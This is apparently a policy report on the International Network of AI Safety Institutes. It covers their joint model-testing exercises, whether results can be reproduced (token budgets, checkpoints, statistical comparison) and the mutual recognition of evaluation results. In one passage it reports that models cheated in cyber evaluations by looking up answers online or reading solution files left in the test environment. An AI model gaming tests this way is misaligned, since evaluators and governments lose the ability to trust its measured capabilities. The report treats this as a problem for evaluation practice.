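Using public models made cooperation much easier, because no developer had to agree to share an unreleased product with nine or ten governments and the institutes could work without a release deadline. The exercises therefore do not show whether the Network could keep a model confidential, test it within a few weeks or agree on a warning while the developer waited to release it. No government had to act on a partner's findings either. The members wrote in their February summary that nobody should read the results as a judgement on whether a model was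 fit for release.

The subjects tested were also fairly safe to share. Members tested hacking with published challenges and one French benchmark, and no exercise covered biological or chemical weapons, where secrecy makes tasks harder to share.

### Who led, who ran the models and who did neither

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to code what each institute did in each exercise. They had 29 records instead of 30 because the US missed the third exercise. They assigned the institute in each record one of four roles, based on its part in the design and whether it ran any models. The totals are as follows.

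| Role | Meaning | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Led the exercise or one of its parts, or wrote its core method | 8 |
| Executing | Did not lead, but ran models | 5 |
| Contributing | Had some other recorded role, such as translation or analysis | 9 |
| Undocumented | No role on record | 7 |

All seven undocumented records come from the pilot, whose report names only the three leaders. The records for each institute in the study's appendix are more informative. "New material" is anything an institute added to the design, such as tasks, tools or its own variation of the test. "Other work" is mostly translation, labelling and analysis.

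| Institute | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Exercises with model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | 3 |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models, new material | Ran models, new material | 2 |
| United States | Led, ran models | Other work | Absent | 1 |
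| Japan | Not recorded | Led, ran models | Other work | 1 |
| France | Not recorded | New material | Ran models, new material | 1 |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Other work | Ran models, new material | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Other work | Ran models | 1 |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Other work | New material | 0 |
| Canada | Not recorded | Other work | Other work | 0 |

All eight records for the leading institutes show that they ran models. Of the 14 records that show what the other institutes did, only five include running models. Adan and colleagues conclude that the institutes that set a test's rules also controlled the means of running it. Japan may be an exception. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists it as a third leader of the July exercise, in which it has no recorded model runs.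 Adan and colleagues follow Seah and colleagues in naming only Singapore and the UK as leaders.

The count also doesn't reflect differences in the amount of work. Running the main fraud tests in nine languages and repeating the February test in one language both count as one exercise with model runs. Reports may also leave out some institutes' roles, since they tend to describe the leaders' work in more detail. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the documents can't show whether an institute chose not to run models or was unable to.

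### Kenya's role

Kenya, the Network's only African member, has no recorded role in the pilot, even though Swahili was one of the languages in which Llama did badly. In February 2025, Kenyan staff reviewed and analyzed the Swahili answers. The two models' results in Swahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions after a warning.

In July, Kenya helped design the test by writing ten new tasks, and the tools they needed, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The tasks were used in other languages too. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, which Singapore's translators changed to Airtel Money in the Hindi version. Kenya also translated the whole set into Kiswahili, labelled the results and helped analyse the cyber records. Its reviewers found that even the safer model had sometimes shared patients' records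 for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. The automated scorers' judgements differed from the Kenyan reviewers' on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks.

But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish between supplying content and authority over the framework, meaning the definitions of harm, the scoring and the analysis. They think Kenya gained a say over content but not over the framework, and they call its part in the July exercise "extractive collaboration", their term for contributing to an evaluation others control.

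That label seems too harsh for the evidence. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both papers, and Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either. At least one model in each exercise was open and Moonshot is free to use, so Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission to run some tests itself. It would have needed computing power and staff time, and it is unclear from the reports whether it lacked these or preferred to use its staff elsewhere. It is still a practical concern that nothing on record shows Kenya could repeat the test alone when the next model comes out.

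### Did partners add capacity or only help the leaders?

One could conclude from these records that two institutes, Singapore's and the UK's, did the core work and the rest assisted. They led all three exercises and ran most of the main tests. Without them the exercises probably would not have happened, whereas losing any one partner would have meant one or two fewer languages. The leaders also had some language skills, and Singapore provided the Hindi analysis even though India is not a member of the Network.

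The partners' work was still essential to the results. In the February exercise, relying on the scorer alone would have changed the verdict on almost one in five Japanese answers. In July, someone had to read the records in each language, and the Canadian explanation of the Farsi scores required people who knew both Farsi and the technology. Author lists suggest that the partners put in a lot of effort too, though they don't show how many hours anyone worked. Adan and colleagues estimate that Singapore and the UK account for 23 of the July paper's 70 authors, and Australia alone for 14. For the February exercise, Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

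Adan and colleagues point out that in July the automated scorers did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the test. The February results do not fit this pattern, since the scorer did worst in Japanese although Japan co-led that exercise.

The exercises therefore let the Network check a model in far more languages than one institute could. Ten institutes can divide that work and do it at the same time, and the leaders could not easily have replaced this help. But the leaders still did most of the work that most national reviews depend on, such as preparing the tests, running them and finding out why they went wrong. A Kiswahili reviewer in Nairobi doesn't free up a cyber specialist's time in London unless the reviewer can also analyse hacking records, as Kenyan staff did in July.

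Some institutes seem to have used the same people for both exercises. Both papers list the same four authors who appear to be from Kenya and the same seven from South Korea. But the UK seems to have used four people for the February exercise and eleven others for the July one. For a small institute, another joint exercise probably takes the same staff away from their other work.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. This would be slower at first, because experienced staff would have to help newcomers and check that their set-ups matched, but it would be the most direct way to increase the number of institutes that can run a review by themselves. The Network was moving in this direction, with the number of institutes recorded as running models rising from three to four to six.

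Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026, and the two papers from January 2026 describe exercises from the year before. CAISI reported that members discussed best practices and open questions in automated testing when they met in San Diego in December 2025. The Network's later publications are guidance, chiefly the best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 under the Network's new name, abbreviated NAAIMES. Shared guidance may prevent some of the mismatches that took up so much time in the pilot, but it gives Kenya and Canada no practice in running a model.

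## Would two institutes get the same result from the same test?

A government that uses a partner's test result instead of repeating the test assumes that its own institute would have got much the same result. The Network's 2024 pilot gave some reason to doubt this, because three institutes at first got different scores for the same model, even on school maths. Some differences come from chance and others from choices the testers make, and a partner who sees only the final percentage can't tell the two apart.

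### Choices that change a score

The two institutes may test different versions of the same model. Developers often give testers a checkpoint, a version saved before the model is finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to get all the way through both of the institute's simulated networks. An institute with only the older checkpoint would have reported weaker attack capabilities for Mythos Preview.

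Even a finished model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. A hosting company may store the weights less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text the model can take in. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026), which members completed in July, advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and compare the scores with the developer's. Evaluators should also record whether the safeguards were on.

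Results can differ by chance because a language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because the provider processes many requests together. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. The reported result therefore depends heavily on how an institute counts successes. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, an institute that averages its attempts will report about 30%, but one that requires only a single success in ten attempts, as US AISI and UK AISI did in their 2024 cyber tests, has a 97% chance of recording the task as solved.

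Agents' results also depend on the tools and software around them. In long attempts, the record of the work becomes too long for the model to take in, so McFadyen and colleagues had the software replace older steps with a summary. They also tested the model with and without feedback from the software on whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, a larger computing budget raised scores by 15.5 percentage points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

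Some tools let a model cheat. It can look up the answer online or find a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026 UK AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. CAISI recommends checking the records for cheating and closing loopholes in the tasks. If only one of two institutes does this, their scores will differ even on identical tasks.

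Elicitation effort is harder to compare because no unit measures it. One team may rewrite its prompts for weeks and another for an afternoon. The Network's guidance warns against tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score. It suggests two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A set of 50 tasks would leave only 10 to 15 for the final score, and at a 60% success rate the margin of error would be 25 to 30 percentage points. The guidance calls these shares a rule of thumb, but an institute with few tasks still has to choose between careful tuning and a precise score.

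Automated scorers and human reviewers often disagreed in the Network's joint exercises. Scoring can also change a result when a program checks every answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

Institutes choose different tasks. In 2024, o1 scored higher than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the American hacking challenges and lower on the British ones. Two institutes can therefore report different percentages for "cyber ability" without either making a mistake.

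### How much the computing budget matters

UK AISI has measured how the computing budget affects test results by running the same models with small and very large token budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) summarises the findings, and McFadyen and colleagues describe the methods for most of them. They tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task and budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than published tests usually allow.

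The institute expressed part of the result as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models on its narrow cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Two institutes could therefore report very different horizons for the same model on the same tasks if they used different token budgets.

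The gap is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to matter most for risk. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack used to test Kimi K3.

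This problem is fairly new. In the Network's exercise of July 2025, doubling the token budget made almost no difference. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with Irregular, an AI security company, reports that many older models stopped making progress early, but that models released since November 2025 can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Newer models also gain more than older ones from a large budget, so institutes that agreed on a common budget would have to keep raising it.

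A larger token budget helps little on some tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On two sets of software tasks, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%, but exceeding the largest budgets usually allowed (about 7 million tokens for one set and 16 million for the other) added little more than a point. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, offers the sensible rule that evaluators can report a single number where a larger budget hardly changes the score, but need a measure that accounts for the budget where it changes the score a lot.

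In cyber tests, the token budget could change a government's decision. UK AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If two governments both set their danger threshold at 20% but tested with these different budgets, one could find the model below the threshold and the other above it, however many tasks they ran.

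A small institute could probably afford to match a partner's token budget on at least one test suite. UK AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper on how agents' results improve with larger budgets, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks. At $10 each, those 535 attempts would cost about $5,350 per model. The cost would rise with harder tasks, more expensive models and tests in other subjects.

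### Telling chance from a real difference

Suppose institutes X and Y each test the same model on 50 hacking tasks. The model solves 30 (60%) in X's test and 24 (48%) in Y's. Before looking for a cause, the institutes should check whether chance could explain the 12-point gap.

The usual method treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the rate for the whole pool. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

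- For X, √(0.60 × 0.40/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points.
- For Y, √(0.48 × 0.52/50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points.
- For the difference, √(0.069² + 0.071²) = 0.099, or 9.9 points.

The 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, either side of the result, from about −7 to +31 points. This range includes zero, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Laboratories that compare measurements often express the same check as a single number, the normalised error:

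E = |x − y| / √(Ux² + Uy²)

Here x and y are the two results, and Ux and Uy are the half-widths of their 95% intervals. If E is 1 or less, the results agree within their stated uncertainty. For X and Y the half-widths are 13.6 and 13.8 points, so E = 12/19.4, or about 0.62. If both had run 200 tasks and each found the same rate as before, the half-widths would be half as large and E would be about 1.24.

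| | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| X's score and 95% interval | 60% (46% to 74%) | 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Y's score and 95% interval | 48% (34% to 62%) | 48% (41% to 55%) |
| Difference and 95% interval | 12 points (−7 to +31) | 12 points (+2 to +22) |
| E | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Do the results agree? | Yes | No |
| Is the score above a danger threshold of 50%? | X yes, Y no | X yes, Y no |

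Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that this standard method makes intervals too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The error is small here because both rates are close to 50%. A method designed for small samples gives an interval of −7 to +30 points. The error would matter more with success rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in tests of dangerous abilities.

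Comparing the two intervals by eye is also risky, because overlapping intervals don't always mean agreement. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) describes an imaginary model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and points out that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, since the intervals overlap. That is right for those scores. With 200 tasks, however, X's and Y's intervals overlap between 53% and 55%, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

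The last row of the table is the most awkward for governments, because a 50% threshold gives opposite verdicts even though the two results agree statistically with 50 tasks. More tasks don't remove the conflict if the rates stay the same. One remedy is to clear a model only if its whole interval lies below the threshold. Both institutes would then withhold clearance in both cases, because Y's interval reaches 62% with 50 tasks and 55% with 200. This rule would produce more false alarms. With 50 tasks, even a model that scored 40% would not be cleared, because its interval reaches 54%.

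A low E is also weak evidence that two institutes test equally well. Running fewer tasks widens their intervals, which lowers E for the same gap between their results. With 50 tasks each and success rates near 50%, any gap of less than about 19 points passes. A 12-point gap fails only once each institute runs about 130 tasks. Institutes using E as a condition for accepting each other's results would therefore also need to set a minimum number of tasks.

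The example also differs from physical measurement because its U covers only the luck of which tasks came up. Laboratories making physical measurements try to include every known source of error in U, such as a badly calibrated instrument. The Princeton researchers quote a similar caution from NIST's draft guidance that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment. If E is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the institutes still have to look for the cause in their records.

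### Running the same tasks

The calculation changes if X and Y run the same 50 tasks and compare their results task by task. Tasks that the model solved at both institutes, or at neither, don't contribute to the difference between their scores. If the model solved b tasks only at X and c tasks only at Y, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of tasks.

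Suppose that all 24 tasks solved at Y were also solved at X, so that b is 6 and c is 0. The standard error falls from 9.9 to 4.6 points and the interval becomes +3 to +21. Dividing the gap by the new half-width gives 1.33 instead of 0.62, so the same scores, which seemed to agree before, now count as different. A simpler calculation supports this. If neither set-up were better, the six tasks solved at only one institute would all favour the same set-up only once in 32 times.

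Pairing helps less when the two institutes get different results on many of the tasks. If the model solved 15 tasks only at X and 9 only at Y, the interval would again be about −7 to +31 points. Several attempts at each task would help separate chance from a lasting difference in set-up.

Pairing also gives staff a short list of tasks to investigate. They can read six pairs of records to see whether, say, Y's agent ran out of tokens or lacked a tool. But both institutes must have the same tasks and exchange results for each one, which requires more trust than exchanging two percentages.

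### What the shared guidance asks for

Two documents from 2026 could help institutes get comparable results, though neither is binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published as a draft on 30 January. The draft covers how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March, and the Network's July guidance still cited the draft.

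According to the Princeton comment, NIST AI 800-2 makes comparability one of its principles for designing a test. Evaluators should document their settings and state the uncertainty that comes from the randomness of the model's answers and from the choice of tasks. They should also consider publishing results for each task, which a partner needs in order to pair them with its own. The draft describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

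The Network's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators always score answers in a comparable way, with the same criteria and the same graders. They should also keep prompts and settings the same if they want to know, for example, which prompt works better. But if they want to measure the most a model can do, they may adapt the prompts to each model, because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about that model's ability. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all settings.

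This flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap for institutes that test for dangerous abilities, because they usually want to find the most a model can do. Two institutes could follow the guidance and still put very different amounts of effort into elicitation. The guidance recommends no token budget and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for how close two scores must be before one can replace the other.

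The bigger omission is AI agents. The guidance covers automated tests of models but excludes tests of agents, safeguards and uplift (how much an AI system improves what a person can do). Most of what the British and American institutes tested in Claude, o1 and Kimi K3 falls under those exclusions. For agents, the guidance refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, which does cover them. The Princeton researchers objected that the NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also wanted evaluators to reword instructions, change data formats and deliberately introduce faults, to see how much an agent's results depend on such details.

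Research on budgets suggests a possible rule for agents. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of budgets and compare models only at matched ones. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more computing stops adding to the tasks a model can solve, and is sharing this work with international partners. If two institutes each published a curve of scores against tokens, a reader could compare their scores at the same budget even if one institute had stopped at fewer tokens.

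Some of the other gaps may close soon. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the American centre, by then called CAISSI, was asking for comments on a draft about uplift studies.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A partner can only judge whether a result would hold at home if the first institute reports how it got it. The Canadian institute proposes a minimum for every report:

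- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including how evaluators scored the answers and how far humans checked the scoring
- the exact model and its settings
- the uncertainty and the limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

A common template would make this easier. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in February 2026 that participants in the Network's discussions had not agreed on how flexible such a template should be. The Canadian institute favours templates that allow for different kinds of test.

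It also recommends a different level of detail for each of three groups of readers. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, which it says include the Network's members, could receive more sensitive material, such as jailbreak methods, over secure channels. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who keep a data set secret should still describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

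Keeping test questions secret also reduces the risk that later models will be trained on them. Developers can generate new training questions from published ones, so the Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large part of a test set to reduce this risk substantially. It suggests that the Network's members are well placed to keep private sets and use them to check whether scores on the public part are too high.

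Treating all ten members as trusted recipients may be optimistic. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that it is in the two institutes' own interest to share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Her caution seems justified for weapons-related tasks, since each additional recipient adds a way for them to leak. In 2024, UK AISI shared its private jailbreak with only one partner, US AISI.

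Secrecy makes comparison hardest in the areas where governments most need it. Outsiders can repeat a school maths test from a public report, but not a private test of biological knowledge. For such tests, an institute could give one partner some of its private tasks, perhaps 50, and keep the rest. The two could then compare their results on each shared task. If a later model did much better on the shared tasks than on the others, that would suggest the shared tasks had leaked.

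## What would it mean for one country to accept another's test results?

Even if two institutes could be sure of getting the same score from the same test, their governments would still have to agree on what to do with it. A country could accept a partner's data, its judgement or its decision. The data are the scores and the records behind them. The judgement is a conclusion from the data, for example that a model exceeds a danger threshold. The decision is what a government then does, such as warning hospitals or asking a developer to delay a release.

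### Data, judgement and decision

In the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, the model got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Suppose that two imaginary countries, P and Q, accept this figure without repeating the test, and that both call a model dangerous if it would succeed in at least 20% of attempts. They can still reach different conclusions if they treat uncertainty differently. P compares the measured rate of 10% with the threshold and concludes that the model is below it. Q clears a model only if its whole 95% interval lies below the threshold. With one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%, so Q doesn't clear the model.

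Even if two countries agree on the judgement, they may still make different decisions. Suppose P comes to agree with Q, and both estimate that releasing the model adds a 2% chance of a serious hospital outage within a year. An outage would cost P €1 billion and Q, whose hospitals have poor backups, €5 billion. Delaying the model would cost each country €50 million in lost benefits. (All these figures are invented.) The expected damage is €20 million in P and €100 million in Q, so P can reasonably allow the release while Q reasonably asks for a delay.

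| What a country accepts | Example | Work it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The model succeeded in one of ten attempts | Building, running and scoring the test | The chance to catch errors by repeating the test |
| Judgement | The model is above the danger threshold | The same, plus interpretation | Its own threshold and its own way of treating uncertainty |
| Decision | The developer should delay the release | The whole review | Control over what happens at home |

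A country that accepted another's test data would get most of the benefit with the least political difficulty, provided it received the test records as well as the percentage score.

### What researchers have proposed

In 2024 CSIS, a think tank in Washington, made one of the more modest proposals, under which institutes would agree on definitions and test methods to give regulators a "common measuring stick". Each government would still set its own required level, as governments do for cars and aircraft, but a developer would no longer have to prove that a model was safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. CSIS did not ask any country to accept another's judgment of a model, and it cautioned that the law might prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models.

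The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, published a similar proposal. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended that members share some test results, so that institutes without access to a model would still know about its risks. But they noted that sharing could make developers less willing to let an institute test their models, and that some results would bear on national security. They suggested secure channels like those financial intelligence units use to exchange information, and thought that countries which already share intelligence might keep the most sensitive methods among themselves.

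Adan, Guest and Araujo also wanted to keep decisions about how much risk is acceptable outside the Network, because they depend on values. Yet they hoped that cooperation would produce shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds". These aims seem to conflict, since choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk to accept. Members could agree on how to measure a model's distance from a threshold and let each government set the threshold itself.

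The Future Society, a non-profit, went further in *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy website ahead of the Network's first meeting. It proposed mutual recognition of safety evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would gain credibility across the whole Network. This would avoid redundant tests and reduce cost and bureaucracy for developers. The article gives no estimate of the savings and no procedure for recognition, though it proposes a secretariat that could standardise evaluations. It leaves open whether "credibility" means that other members would trust the scores or approve the model.

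*Looking Ahead*, a 2025 policy brief from Oxford by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, proposed that UK AISI and the EU's AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results and measure risks in compatible ways, while each jurisdiction sets its own thresholds. The two bodies could begin with a memorandum of understanding and agree on who evaluates which systems. Where a method is uncertain, both might interpret the same results separately. This duplication seems worthwhile, because interpreting results a second time takes far less work than repeating the test.

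But their conditions would exclude much of what the British and American institutes did in 2024. Thurnherr and colleagues would limit the two bodies' joint testing to models already on the market, and keep tests that need sensitive information or special access separate. Recognition would therefore help least before a release, when time is shortest. It would also have been one-sided at first, because when the brief appeared in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. The brief suggested that British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office, and help developers show that they comply with EU law.

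Under a more ambitious scheme, countries would not need to exchange individual results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, for meeting international oversight standards. Each certified country would supervise its own developers. Other states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. According to GovAI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the scheme is modelled on how international bodies oversee civil aviation and shipping.

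Under this scheme, a country accepts a partner's system of oversight and the decisions it produces. For this to work, states must first agree on minimum standards, and enough large markets must adopt the import bans. The United States is the difficult case because many leading developers are based there. If it declined certification, other countries would have to either ban goods made with some of the best models or drop the threat of a ban. The scheme would probably work better on small countries that wanted to attract lax developers.

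*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead recommends a treaty under which models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need strict oversight. A network of institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Members would then have a common decision to accept, but their governments would first have to give the network a power that almost none of the institutes has at home.

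### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. Such a body could provide a basis for mutual recognition, because countries would be accepting results from tests that developers had to undergo. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not sign the call. The Network members that signed were Australia, Canada, Singapore and the EU.

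Britain, France and Japan joined a softer text seven weeks later. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

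This promise about data is useful because a standard format would let a government see at once whether a partner had used the same model version and a comparable token budget. But the signatories did not agree to act on one another's findings. They referred to safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, but a government can recognise a standard and still insist on doing its own testing against it. The promise also excludes sensitive findings, which will probably include much of the work on biological weapons. The United States, where many leading developers are based, and the EU, the Network's only regulator, did not sign the declaration and are not bound by it.

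Agreements between pairs of countries have gone no further. In October the British and Canadian governments renewed their partnership to focus on sharing information about risks and "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Coordinated evaluations could save work if each institute ran different tests, but the announced aims don't include accepting each other's results. Britain and Norway followed in November with a *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose subjects include AI security and international governance.

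Germany is a less settled partner because its institute is so new. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), the government decided to create it on 8 June 2026 but left its scope open. A month later, Germany and France agreed that their institutes would cooperate, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. When Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Chancellor Friedrich Merz in Berlin in October, their *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026) treated AI mainly as an industrial matter. They announced a "tech corridor" to connect growing AI companies with industrial customers, along with cooperation on hybrid threats, space and quantum technology. The statement does not mention testing AI models or recognising results.

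A proposed digital partnership between Britain and the EU might be a better way to arrange mutual recognition. It would cover cybersecurity and AI, as Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. It would also connect Britain, whose institute has some of the longest testing experience, with the EU, the member with the strongest legal powers. It is unclear whether the partnership will extend to test results.

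### Why there is often little to recognise

When governments recognise each other's product tests, they usually spare the manufacturer a second compulsory test. Most AI institutes have no compulsory test to waive, because they don't regulate developers.

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyber-attacks, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of models before wider release. Because developers may decline, a foreign government can't count on an American result for any particular model. A cyber test also wouldn't measure biological risk.

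The lack of approvals has one advantage for cooperation. A British minister can act on a Canadian report without a treaty, because no British law requires a British test first. A government can start relying on a report as soon as it trusts it, but such reliance doesn't give institutes the certainty they need to plan their staffing.

According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), one of the most consequential open questions is what should happen when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk. If the answer includes a power to restrict a model, Germany will also have to decide whether a foreign institute's finding can trigger that power.

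### What EU law allows

The European Commission does have decisions to make. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

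Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. They must meet the conditions that Article 68 sets for the Act's scientific panel, which are expertise in AI, independence from any developer, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. None of these conditions concerns nationality, so the Act does not appear to rule out a British or Japanese specialist. Appointing a foreign institute would be more contentious. A developer might argue that UK AISI is not independent of AI companies because it relies on their goodwill for access to their models.

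For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act neither requires the Commission to accept a foreign institute's findings nor forbids it to consider them. Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the information it needs to assess compliance, which could presumably include a report the developer had received from UK AISI. If that report contained enough information, the AI Office might not need to run its own test, because the Act allows compliance tests only when the documents are insufficient.

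That would be reliance, and the Act does not provide for mutual recognition. For certain high-risk AI systems, Article 39 allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to carry out the assessments that European bodies would otherwise do, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Article 88 also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, so a foreign institute could supply data, and perhaps a judgement, but the Commission would still make the decision.

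A developer could challenge a restriction in court, where the Commission would struggle to defend a decision based on a foreign test whose tasks and records it could not disclose. The Commission may also have difficulty sending results to foreign institutes. Article 78 permits it to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it, but UK AISI and the American centre are not regulators, so it is doubtful that this provision covers them.

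### Objections and replies

Countries tolerate different amounts of risk, and some critics would reject mutual recognition for that reason alone. This is a good argument against accepting another country's decisions but a weak one against accepting its data. In the earlier example, P and Q disagreed about nearly everything except the number of successful attempts, yet both saved the work of running the test. But risk tolerance also affects which tests an institute runs. UK AISI does not work on bias, so a government concerned about biased hiring tools would find no British data to accept.

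Developers might also choose the most lenient tester. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one institute's test, and that a pass from one institute counts everywhere. A developer that can try three institutes and report only the best result has a 27% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9³). If all three had to pass the model, the chance would fall to 0.1%, but the institutes would again be testing every model three times. These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent. Institutes that share tasks and software will tend to miss the same things, which makes it less useful for a developer to try another institute or for an institute to repeat another's test.

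A simpler remedy is to register every test before it begins and count every result, so that a developer can't hide a failure. The partners, rather than the developer, could also choose the testing institute. Certification of jurisdictions, as Trager and colleagues propose, would penalise leniency more directly, because a country with lax oversight could lose its certificate and its developers could lose their export markets. The danger of developers seeking out lenient institutes is small at present because there are hardly any approvals to obtain, but it would grow with every government that made testing compulsory.

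Liability is harder to resolve. If Q relies on P's report and the report is wrong, Q's citizens will suffer the harm, and they can't vote P's ministers out. The Paris Declaration acknowledges that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but proposes no rule. Reliance avoids the worst of the problem because Q keeps the decision and the responsibility for it. A mutual recognition agreement would need more protection, such as a duty on P to report errors quickly and a right for Q to suspend recognition and run its own test. It would also have to say whether P owes compensation. An institute that expected to pay for its mistakes would probably refuse to let others use its results or hedge them so heavily that they were of little use.

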